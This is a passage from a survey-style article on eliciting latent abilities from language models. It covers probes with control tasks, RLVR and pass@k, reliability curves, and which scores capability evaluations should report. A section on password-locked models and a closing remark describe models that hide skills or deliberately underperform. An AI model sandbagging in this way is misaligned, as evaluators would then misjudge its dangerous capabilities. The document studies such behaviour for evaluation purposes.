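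In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether a probe's accuracy reflects what a model's hidden states contain or what the probe has memorised. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. A small neural network scored 97.3 percent on the real labels and 92.8 percent on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the network and 26 for the linear probe. The network's high score on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about what the hidden states contain.

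Selectivity measures more than the probe, because scores on random labels also depend on the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that these scores dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a random model.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used a similar control for factual answers in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a separate paper with the same main title as Sok and colleagues'. They trained a probe to distinguish the first token of the correct answer from those of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. On questions that eight open models got wrong, the probe succeeded 27 to 31 percent of the time. A second probe, trained with a random option marked as correct, succeeded 10 to 15 percent of the time, about as often as a guess among nine options. The first probe therefore passes this test, although it missed the correct answer on most of the questions the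 models got wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues tested their probe on new questions, so it could not have relied on memorised answers. The probe was also linear, and linear probes tend to have high selectivity, according to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

### What a probe may be tracking

A probe can predict which answers are right by detecting which questions are easy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe's success as evidence about the model only to the extent that the probe outperforms a classifier that uses the question's text alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to a measure of question difficulty when predicting correctness. They could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is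 constant. Gekhman and colleagues' knowledge score, K, also compares answers to the same question, so it controls for difficulty too.

Probes may also respond to how strongly a model associates an answer with the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, 2025) give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The answer is wrong, but the model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, and the same association gives the right answer when the question is where he studied.

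Cheang and colleagues separated such errors from those in which the model made little use of the subject. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Errors with a weak link to the subject | Errors with a strong link to the subject |
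|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which require no access to the model, did almost as well as the probe on the errors with a weak link. The probe did better than page views on the other errors but was still not reliable. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, all the answers to a question share a subject, so the subject's popularity can't explain the probe's success, though a strong link between the subject and one particular answer might.

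Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether probes measure correctness or the model's judgement of its own answer. The two usually agree, so Lu collected cases where they conflict, namely right answers that the model rejected when asked about them and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu then fitted a simple probe to right and wrong answers about mathematics and applied it to answers about films, and vice versa. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, the probe scored the endorsed wrong answer higher than the rejected right one in 57 to 87 percent of comparisons.

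This is a hard test, because the model's judgement is wrong in every case, and any signal that shares some of its errors will do badly. Lu also tested only simple linear probes. But the result suggests that a probe trained on correctness can end up measuring what the model would label correct. That is still a kind of recognition, but it would not help much when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

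### Probes on new data

If a probe reads a general signal of correctness, it should also work on questions unlike those in its training set. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes fail on tasks that differ markedly from the one they were trained on. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that even superficial changes in wording make probes less accurate.

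Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that probes pick up features such as the length of an answer. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to judge whether the added word was right. They balanced the examples so that an answer's length or style alone could not predict the label. Probes trained on one set of questions scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, where 0.5 is chance.

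These scores show that some of the signal carries over, but they are too low for choosing answers reliably. The balancing also doesn't prevent a non-linear probe from relying on answer length. If short answers are right more often, the probe can learn that "True" after a short answer is usually right and "False" usually wrong. Bhandari and colleagues got their best results with non-linear probes.

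*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models contain both general and subject-specific signals of truth, which could explain the conflicting findings. Gekhman and colleagues' result covers four kinds of fact, so a probe trained on those may do worse on others.

### Editing the first step

Even a perfect probe would show only that the hidden states contain the information, and the model might never use it. To find out whether it does, researchers run causal tests, in which they change something inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

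Ruscio and Thompson edited the final hidden state, h, just before a model chose the first token of its answer. Each token's score depends on how far h points in the direction of that token's row in the output matrix. If u is the direction of the correct token, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

h′ = h + (T − u·h) × u

where T is the median value of u·h on questions the model answered correctly. The edit gives the correct token the support that a correct token typically has. Ruscio and Thompson applied it to questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, on which the correct token had not come first.

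With the edit, the eight models wrote the right first token in 82.7 to 92.5 percent of these failures, but the full answer was right in only 30.5 to 38.0 percent. The first-token result is weak evidence of knowledge because the answer key determined which token to push up, and the same edit could presumably push up a wrong one. The full answer is better evidence because the model has to write the rest without help, but the first token may still work as a hint, as it does in cueing.

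The edit also provides a check on whether answers readable from the middle layers are close to being produced, since such answers should be easier to recover. Among failures in which the correct token was about equally far behind its main rival, Ruscio and Thompson found that the edit restored the first token 7 to 16 points less often when the answer was readable with the logit lens than when it was not. The difference was statistically clear in only five of the eight models.

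Another of their experiments comes closer to showing that a model uses a stored answer. For 18 to 45 questions per model, they found one prompt format that produced the right answer and another that did not, such as "Question" and "Answer" in place of "Q" and "A". They copied the hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network. The model then ranked the first token of the right answer highest in 56 to 89 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 percent when the state came from a different question. The copied state must have carried information specific to the fact. However, the model could already state all of these facts in some format, so the experiment doesn't show that models store answers they never give.

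### Switching off one block

Li and colleagues traced some failures to a single part of the network. They looked for questions on which a model ranked the correct option first in a multiple-choice format but wrote a wrong answer when asked directly. They then switched off one layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position in the text separately, and had the model answer again.

By Li and colleagues' criterion, the failure pattern appeared in only 35 of 303 records, or about 12 percent. Each record is the result of one version of a model on one test, so this is not the share of questions affected. The researchers studied six cases in detail, including a Llama model in which they had created the failure by pruning (removing some of the network's weights). As a control, they silenced the same block on "healthy" questions, which the model already answered correctly.

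| Model | Test | Failures repaired by silencing the block (%) | Failures repaired by silencing attention in the same layer (%) | Healthy answers spoiled by silencing the block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | LogiQA | 90.0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | LogiQA | 85.9 | 23.6 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, QAT version | LogiQA | 83.1 | 4.2 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | PIQA | 87.5 | 17.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | ARC-Challenge | 67.6 | 33.8 | 1.3 |
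| Llama-3.1 8B, pruned | PIQA | 92.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 |

Silencing the block repaired 68 to 92 percent of the failures, far more than silencing attention. It changed at most 12 percent of the correct answers to wrong ones in any of the six cases, whereas switching answers indiscriminately would have changed most of them. This check matters for PIQA because its questions have only two options, so any switch away from a wrong answer corrects it.

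Li and colleagues also caused the failure deliberately, by pushing the model's internal state along a chosen direction in a related set of six cases. Pushing one way fixed 42.5 to 97.5 percent of failures, and pushing the other way made the model fail on 10 to 97.5 percent of healthy questions. Together with the healthy controls, this is strong causal evidence that these blocks can make a model write something other than its top-ranked option.

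The effect of silencing the block is weaker evidence that the ranking reflects knowledge. Li and colleagues used the answer key to select questions on which the ranking was right, and even a model that guesses will rank the right answer first on about a quarter of four-option questions. If silencing the block only makes the written answer match the ranking, it will also correct written answers where the ranking was right by chance. It would also introduce errors where the ranking is wrong and the written answer is right. To test whether the model becomes more accurate overall, researchers would need to silence the block on every question in the test.

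## Does training turn reachable answers into given answers?

Supplying the first token of an answer or editing a hidden state requires the answer key for every question. Training uses the key only for the training questions, so its effect on new questions is a fairer test of what the oracle gap contains. If the gap is latent ability, light training should raise the output score and leave the oracle score roughly unchanged, because the model would start giving answers it could already reach. If training teaches the model something new, the oracle score should rise too. If the right answers in the gap are lucky guesses, training on some questions should not help the model give them on others.

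Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes a group of answers to each training question, and a program checks them and gives each a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In GRPO, the most common version, the program then computes an advantage for each answer,

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

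and adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight answers are right, A is about 1.73 for each of the two and −0.58 for each of the others.

If all eight answers are wrong, every A is zero and the question has no effect on the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that plain RLVR therefore gets no signal from questions just beyond the model's reach. The model can still improve on those questions through what it learns from easier ones.

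### Base models catch up when they get more tries

The best-known test of RLVR is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It compared models before and after RLVR, giving them up to 1,024 tries per question. The mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the programming and visual tests used other models. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 tries per question.

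In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

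The results from the first 150 steps fit the prediction for latent ability very well. Accuracy on new problems more than doubled, while pass@256 barely changed. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new ones fell by 4.4 points. By then the model was probably learning the training problems themselves more than how to solve problems in general.

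On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Guessing is a serious concern because a program that picked random numbers from AIME's answer range of 0 to 999 would solve about 64 percent of the problems in 1,024 tries, or about 19 of the 30, as many as the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were just guessing. They removed 12 AIME problems that the model could sometimes answer correctly without any working, then read the base model's solutions to the hardest of the remaining problems it had solved. Five of the six clear cases had at least one valid solution, as did 24 of 25 on GSM8K. They found the same pattern on programming problems, where lucky successes are unlikely. These checks make it hard to dismiss the base models' successes as guesses, although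 the number of AIME problems is tiny.

A fall in the oracle score may also reflect a loss of variety. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower variety explains only part of the difference.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Suppose a model never solves a certain problem properly but guesses the right number in 1 percent of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 0.01, but its pass@256 is 0.92. If RLVR removes these lucky guesses, pass@256 will fall even though the model has lost nothing of value.

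Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. This metric uses the ordinary pass@k formula but counts a sample as correct only if both its answer and its chain of thought are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up at large K, as base models usually do. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems were released after the base model's training data cutoff.

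Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 10 percent of a model's solutions are valid. Valid solutions reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, and faulty ones 10 percent. The average reward is then 0.18, and A averages about 1.87 for valid solutions and −0.21 for faulty ones. Training favours valid reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. But a faulty solution with the right answer still gets the full reward, and a substantial share of the trained model's right answers to easier training problems came with flawed reasoning.

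The judge in these tests was a language model with 8 billion parameters, which checked each solution several times. If it sometimes accepted faulty reasoning, that would mostly have helped the base model, so such errors can't explain the trained model's lead, though the judge could have exaggerated the lead by rejecting valid but untidy solutions. The lead also didn't appear on every benchmark. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, the base model solved the problems properly within a few tries, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

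### Does longer training help?

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that most RLVR runs stop too early. The developers of ProRL, a much longer run with measures to keep the model exploring, argue that it expanded what their model could solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *The Invisible Leash*, using 1,024 to 16,384 samples per question on most benchmarks. Four of ProRL's developers co-wrote the paper.

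For the second ProRL model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, they sorted 3,404 questions by which model had solved them at least once:

- Both models solved 2,388 questions and neither solved 793.
- Only the ProRL model solved 48, of which 39 were outside mathematics.
- Only the starting model solved 175.

Two sets of samples from the same model would also differ on some questions, but the gains and losses should be about equal. The ratio of 175 to 48 is much too uneven for chance to explain. One of the 14-billion-parameter comparisons had 23 losses and 16 gains, which could easily be chance.

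Longer training brought some new successes. On three kinds of puzzle, including a hard form of graph colouring, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest number of tries tested. On another set of graph-colouring puzzles, the ProRL model solved 96 percent with one try and the starting model solved 12 percent, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 tries. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28 percent with one try and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 tries the ProRL model scored 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent.

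The scores on AIME 2024 are much less informative, because guessing random numbers from 0 to 999 would solve over 99.9 percent of the problems in 8,192 tries. With that many tries, the starting model solved 93.3 percent and the earlier ProRL model 83.3 percent. The ProRL model may have scored lower only because it tried fewer different numbers. Wu and colleagues found that training made final answers less varied in every comparison. For DAPO-32B, the average variety in 32 answers fell from the equivalent of about five equally common answers to fewer than two, while accuracy rose from 43.0 to 61.3 percent.

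### Which answers does training bring out?

Li and colleagues compared two base models with their RLVR-trained versions, question by question, on 300 questions each from GSM8K and DART-Math, two sets of mathematics problems, with 200 samples per question. In all four comparisons, the output score rose, by 1.7 to 14.7 points, while the oracle score stayed the same or fell. The trained models gave 11 to 68 new right answers per comparison and lost 6 to 24 old ones.

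The table shows their results on DART-Math. It also includes results for a family of OLMo models, which they tested on 150 questions with 64 samples each.

| Model | Training after the base model | Output score (%) | Oracle score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 55.0 | 96.0 |
| DAPO-32B | RLVR | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 68.3 | 94.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | RLVR | 80.3 | 93.3 |
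| OLMo | None | 12.7 | 74.0 |
| OLMo | RLVR on mathematics | 25.3 | 60.7 |
| OLMo | Supervised fine-tuning for reasoning | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| OLMo | Supervised fine-tuning and human feedback | 67.3 | 85.3 |

In all four comparisons, the base model had already reached every new right answer in its 200 samples. On DART-Math, training had few chances to produce anything new, because the two base models had already reached right answers to 96 and 94 percent of the questions, leaving only 12 and 18. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a smaller model. On 29 GSM8K problems that the model got right only after training, the base model was already right in 23.5 percent of single samples, and it solved all 29 within 64 samples.

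How often the base model had been right is more informative. Li and colleagues looked at questions whose correct answers the base model could reach but did not give in its normal output. Where more than 35 percent of its samples had been correct, the trained model answered correctly 85 to 92 percent of the time. This rate was usually lower where correct samples had been rarer. RLVR thus mainly turns reachable answers into given answers on questions the base model already got right quite often. It is less effective on the remaining questions, where correct samples are most likely to be lucky guesses.

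Some of the gain has little to do with mathematics. The trained models kept only 41 to 50 percent of their newly right answers when Li and colleagues gave them the base models' prompt format. Du and colleagues saw the same effect early in training. A short run raised the share of answers in the required format from 9 to 53 percent, and accuracy under a strict grader from 5.0 to 17.5 percent. Accuracy under a grader that ignored formatting changed much less. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy under that second grader rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so longer training did improve the model's reasoning.

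The fall in DAPO-32B's oracle score was not due to too few samples. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of samples to 400 on half of the questions, the trained model's score stayed at 85.3 percent, while the base model's rose slightly to 96.0 percent.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, had a different effect. It raised both scores for OLMo. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every k. Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RLVR using the same base model and dataset. On Minerva, RLVR had the higher pass@1, at 40.8 percent against 36.0 percent for supervised fine-tuning. With 256 tries, supervised fine-tuning reached 66.9 percent, the base model 63.2 and RLVR 55.2. Worked solutions can contain steps that the model would never have tried, which would explain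 why they extend its reach more than rewarding its own attempts does.

### Replacing a few tokens

If RLVR mostly makes a model choose better among things it could already write, the trained model's text should differ from the base model's in only a few places. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* on four pairs of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The base model solved MATH-500 problems by greedy decoding, and at each step they computed which token the trained model would have chosen after the same text. The two models' choices differed at only 1 to 4 percent of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice ranked about second on average among the base model's most likely tokens, and it was almost always in the top five.

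Akgül and colleagues then replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two models disagreed, and let the base model continue from there. The corrected solutions scored exactly as well as the trained model's, but random replacements did not help.

However, the exact match follows almost entirely from the design. Under greedy decoding, replacing every token on which the two models disagree with the trained model's choice produces the text the trained model would have written by itself. Similarly, a chess master who overrules a beginner whenever they disagree will play the master's own game, and even if they agree on 97 moves out of 100, that doesn't mean the beginner could have played it.

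The experiment shows that the changes are few and mostly promote tokens that were already likely under the base model, but it doesn't show that the base model could have produced the whole solution. A 1,000-token solution with 2 percent of its tokens replaced has 20 replacements. If the base model gave each of these a probability of 30 percent and all of them were necessary, it would make all 20 choices about once in 29 billion tries. In practice, many replacements are probably harmless changes of wording, so the true chance could be far higher, and measuring it requires sampling from the base model.

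A second experiment is better evidence for latent ability because it uses no tokens from an RLVR-trained model. Akgül and colleagues chose 50 problems that the base model solved only some of the time, and used 20 of the model's own solutions to each. They trained an add-on to favour the choices in right solutions over those in wrong ones at points where the base model was uncertain. The add-on had less than half a percent as many parameters as the model. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six benchmarks from 35.1 to 47.2 percent, at a cost of about $5. Two RLVR-trained versions of the same model scored 41.0 and 48.5 percent and cost an estimated $600 and $6,300.

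Fifty problems seem far too few to teach a model much mathematics, so it must already have had most of the skill. But part of the gain may again come from formatting. The scores also count single answers, so they don't show how training affected the oracle score.

### A skill hidden on purpose

Nobody knows in advance which hidden skills an ordinary model has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) avoids this problem by hiding skills on purpose. The researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Because the models could still do the tasks with the password, the researchers knew what full recovery would look like.

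A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability, even when they covered only a narrow part of the subject. Reinforcement learning, which used only judgements of the model's own answers, also worked in many cases but was less reliable. This is probably because a well-locked model seldom produces a good answer to reward, whereas a demonstration provides one.

These models are a clear case of light training revealing an ability that ordinary testing would miss. They also suggest that failing to bring out an ability with reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the model lacks it. But the researchers caution that a password lock differs from failures that may occur naturally. Because training installed the lock, a little more training may easily remove it, while a skill that a model fails to show for other reasons could be harder to recover.

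### How to tell eliciting from teaching

Training that improves a model may have elicited an ability or taught it. The amount of data is one clue, since a few examples can carry only so much new information, but even a small dataset can teach. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or beyond the edge of their reach, then applied RLVR. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5. Judged by this oracle score, a few dozen examples helped teach the models something.

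Part of that rise may also come from the teacher's instructions, which asked for several approaches to each problem. This may have made the models' answers more varied and produced more correct answers by luck in 256 tries. But pass@1 also rose in every model, which variety alone would not explain.

Transfer to untrained questions is another clue, though it separates skills from memorised answers better than it separates old skills from new ones. A model that improves only on the questions it practised has probably memorised answers, while one that also improves on other kinds of question has a more general skill, which may be new. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with unfamiliar structures.

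The most informative check is to give the same training to a model that lacks the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training is teaching the skill. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *RL Grokking Recipe* by inventing a task that no model could have learned beforehand. They turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a small programming language with new puzzles. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. If the attempts were independent, its average success rate was very likely below about 0.02 percent.

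Plain RLVR made no progress, as expected when every reward is zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved all 100 test puzzles. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The result is compatible with what Yue and colleagues found for plain RLVR, because partial credit supplied information that a right-or-wrong reward lacks.

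Researchers can also control what a model learns before RLVR begins. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RLVR failed to transfer a skill to a new kind of context when the earlier training data included almost no examples of that context. When such examples made up more than 1 percent of the data, RLVR succeeded and raised pass@128 by up to 60 points. The gains came on problems that were difficult for the model but not out of reach.

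Studies disagree about whether a model that has two separate skills can learn to combine them through reinforcement learning alone. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that it can if both skills are strong enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended short combinations to longer ones, but only if the model had first seen worked examples of short combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed on problems that needed both. The outcome may depend on whether the model ever combines the skills successfully by itself. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), where right answers were rare at first, accuracy on chains of four text operations stayed below 3 percent with reinforcement learning alone. When a supervised warm-up first brought accuracy to 40 to 48 percent, reinforcement learning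 raised it to about 50 to 61 percent.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that a model gains one when it learns to complete a long chain of familiar steps reliably. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. It will solve the problem in about 0.08 percent of attempts, so 128 samples will usually contain no success. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 percent, the model will solve the problem in 36 percent of attempts. In a test with 128 samples, this would look like a new ability, although the model could already do each step most of the time.

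## Which score a capability evaluation should report

A model that solves a 20-step problem in 0.08 percent of its attempts is little help to someone who asks once. But an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts and test each result has a better than 99.9 percent chance of getting a solution from the same model. The output score describes the first situation, and the oracle score describes the second. People who decide whether a model is safe to release also need to know what better prompts, tools or training might later bring out of it. No single score covers all three cases, so the choice of score depends on the use.

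### Reliability curves

The output score and the oracle score are both averages over questions, so neither shows how a model's correct answers are spread across those questions. Suppose model A is right 10 percent of the time on every question, while model B is always right on 40 percent of the questions and never right on the rest.

| Tries per question | Model A, at least one right (%) | Model B, at least one right (%) |
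|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 34 | 40 |
| 5 | 41 | 40 |
| 16 | 81 | 40 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 40 |

B leads 40 to 10 with one try, but A overtakes it at five tries and leads 81 to 40 at sixteen. Asking which model is better only makes sense for a fixed number of tries.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose reporting the spread itself. Let p(i) be the probability that one answer to question i is right, which they estimate from many samples. For any threshold τ between 0 and 1, they compute the share of questions that the model solves with at least that probability:

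G(τ) = (number of questions with p(i) ≥ τ) / (number of questions)

Plotting G against τ gives a reliability curve. Model A's curve stays at 100 percent up to τ = 0.1 and then drops to zero. Model B's curve stays at 40 percent up to τ = 1.

Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × G(τ) dτ

To see why, take a single question with success probability p. Its G is 1 for τ up to p and 0 above p, so the integral adds up the weights from 0 to p. The total is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k tries.

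With k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, and the area under the curve is pass@1: 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. With k = 16, about 81 percent of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.1, the only region where A scores above zero. With k = 1,024, half the weight falls below 0.0007, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever gets a question right.

Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and several RLVR-trained versions of it on probability problems whose test set has only 30 different answers. The original model solved every problem within 8,192 tries, but random guessing among the 30 answers would do the same within a few hundred. On a harder version of the problems, the original model beat the trained ones at large k. Its reliability curve on these problems was high for τ below 0.01 but had dropped sharply by τ = 0.025, so for most of the problems it solved,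 correct answers were very rare.

The curve can also distinguish models with nearly the same output score. On five kinds of problem unlike the training problems, the versions trained with GRPO and GSPO had pass@1 scores of 17.9 and 18.0 percent. The GRPO version solved 22.7 percent of the problems at least 20 percent of the time, compared with 20.3 percent for the GSPO version. But the GSPO version solved 15.4 percent of them at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 12.0 percent for the GRPO version.

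Reliability curves have two weaknesses. The upper end takes many samples to measure, since a model that is right 95 percent of the time still has a 44 percent chance of getting 16 out of 16 samples right. A high threshold also doesn't remove lucky guesses that the model repeats in every sample. On a four-option test, the curve of a model that always picks option B stays near 25 percent up to τ = 1.

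### Right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in the same family need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 recent models answered every question six times.

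Their main measure is pass^k, the probability that k tries are all right. If c of n answers are right, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With five right answers out of six, pass@1 is 83 percent but pass^4 is 5/15, or 33 percent. Like pass@k, pass^k is a weighted average of the reliability curve, but its weights, kτ^(k−1), are largest at high thresholds. Model A's pass^4 would be 0.01 percent and model B's would still be 40 percent.

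The strictest version requires a model to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times, 16 right answers in all. The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent under this rule. The table shows those five and two others.

| Model | One try (%) | Four tries on one question, all right (%) | All 16 tries on a family right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
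| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

For the top five models, repeating the same question lowers the score by only 0.3 to 1.9 points. Requiring correct answers to four different questions lowers it by another 5 to 13 points, and larger families of questions would lower it further. The 86 percent is therefore meaningful only when reported with the family size. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

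Kelly and colleagues also computed an oracle score for each family, which counts the family as solved if any of the 16 answers is right. All 18 models scored between 98.5 and 100 percent, so this score hardly distinguishes the best model from the worst. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. That may overstate the models' ability, because a right answer to one question in a family doesn't show that the model can answer the other three. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but rarely failed the others, so that question was probably harder.

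These are not error rates for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strictest score by 4.4 points. They didn't test people by the same strict standard. Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, so many of them would presumably not get 16 right in a row.

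An AI judge attributed about 73 percent of the wrong answers to errors in reading an image. It attributed 132 of the failures it examined to slips in simple text procedures, mostly by small models. In 42 of these, the model reached the right result but then gave a different final answer.

### A medical question and a programming task

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually reads one answer and has no way to check it. An evaluation for this use should report the output score, measured with the same settings as the product. An oracle score would be badly misleading. A developer could advertise Model A as 81 percent accurate based on 16 tries per question, when it would give the user a right answer 10 percent of the time.

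The output score is more useful when reported with a measure of reliability. Two models can both be right 90 percent of the time, one because it has a 90 percent chance on every question and the other because it is always right on 90 percent of the questions and always wrong on the rest. A user who asks the first model the same question three times will get at least two right answers 97 percent of the time, and any disagreement between the answers is a warning. Asking the second model again never corrects a wrong answer, and if the wrong answer is always the same, the user gets no warning. Patients also word the same question in different ways, so a test of medical questions should include several wordings of each.

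For a coding agent with tests, pass@k describes performance the user can actually get, provided the user can run k tries. The evaluator should let the agent choose a program using the tests it will have in practice, then score that program with separate tests, because automatic checkers accept some wrong programs.

The number of tries also matters. If the agent stops at its first success or after 16 tries, model A averages about 8 tries per task, or 10 per solved task. Model B averages 10 tries per task, or 25 per solved task, because it uses all 16 on every task it can't solve. If limited to one try per task, B needs only 2.5 tries per solved task. A team on a small budget might reasonably prefer B, although A solves twice as many tasks within 16 tries.

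### Dangerous capabilities

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a computer network should worry more about an underestimate, which may lead to the release of a dangerous model, than an overestimate, which may lead to unnecessary restrictions. An attacker can try many times, often see at once whether an attack worked, and improve the prompts and tools between tries. The evaluator should therefore use the setup in which the model performs best and report an oracle score over many attempts.

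A few failed attempts are weak evidence of safety. If n independent attempts at a task all fail, the success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95 percent confidence. That is 26 percent after ten failures, 3 percent after 100 and 0.3 percent after 1,000. Even with a success rate of 0.3 percent, an attacker with 1,000 tries would succeed at least once 95 percent of the time.

An oracle score can also overstate the danger, either by counting lucky guesses or by allowing more tries than an attacker could check. If checking one answer takes weeks of laboratory work, an attacker can't realistically check 1,000. The test should allow roughly as many tries as an attacker could check, plus a margin.

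More tries don't help if something blocks the ability every time, for example if the model refuses to answer or deliberately does worse than it can. Light fine-tuning may then bring the ability out, as it often did with the password-locked models. A thorough assessment therefore needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and some training as well as prompting.

### What developers publish about elicitation

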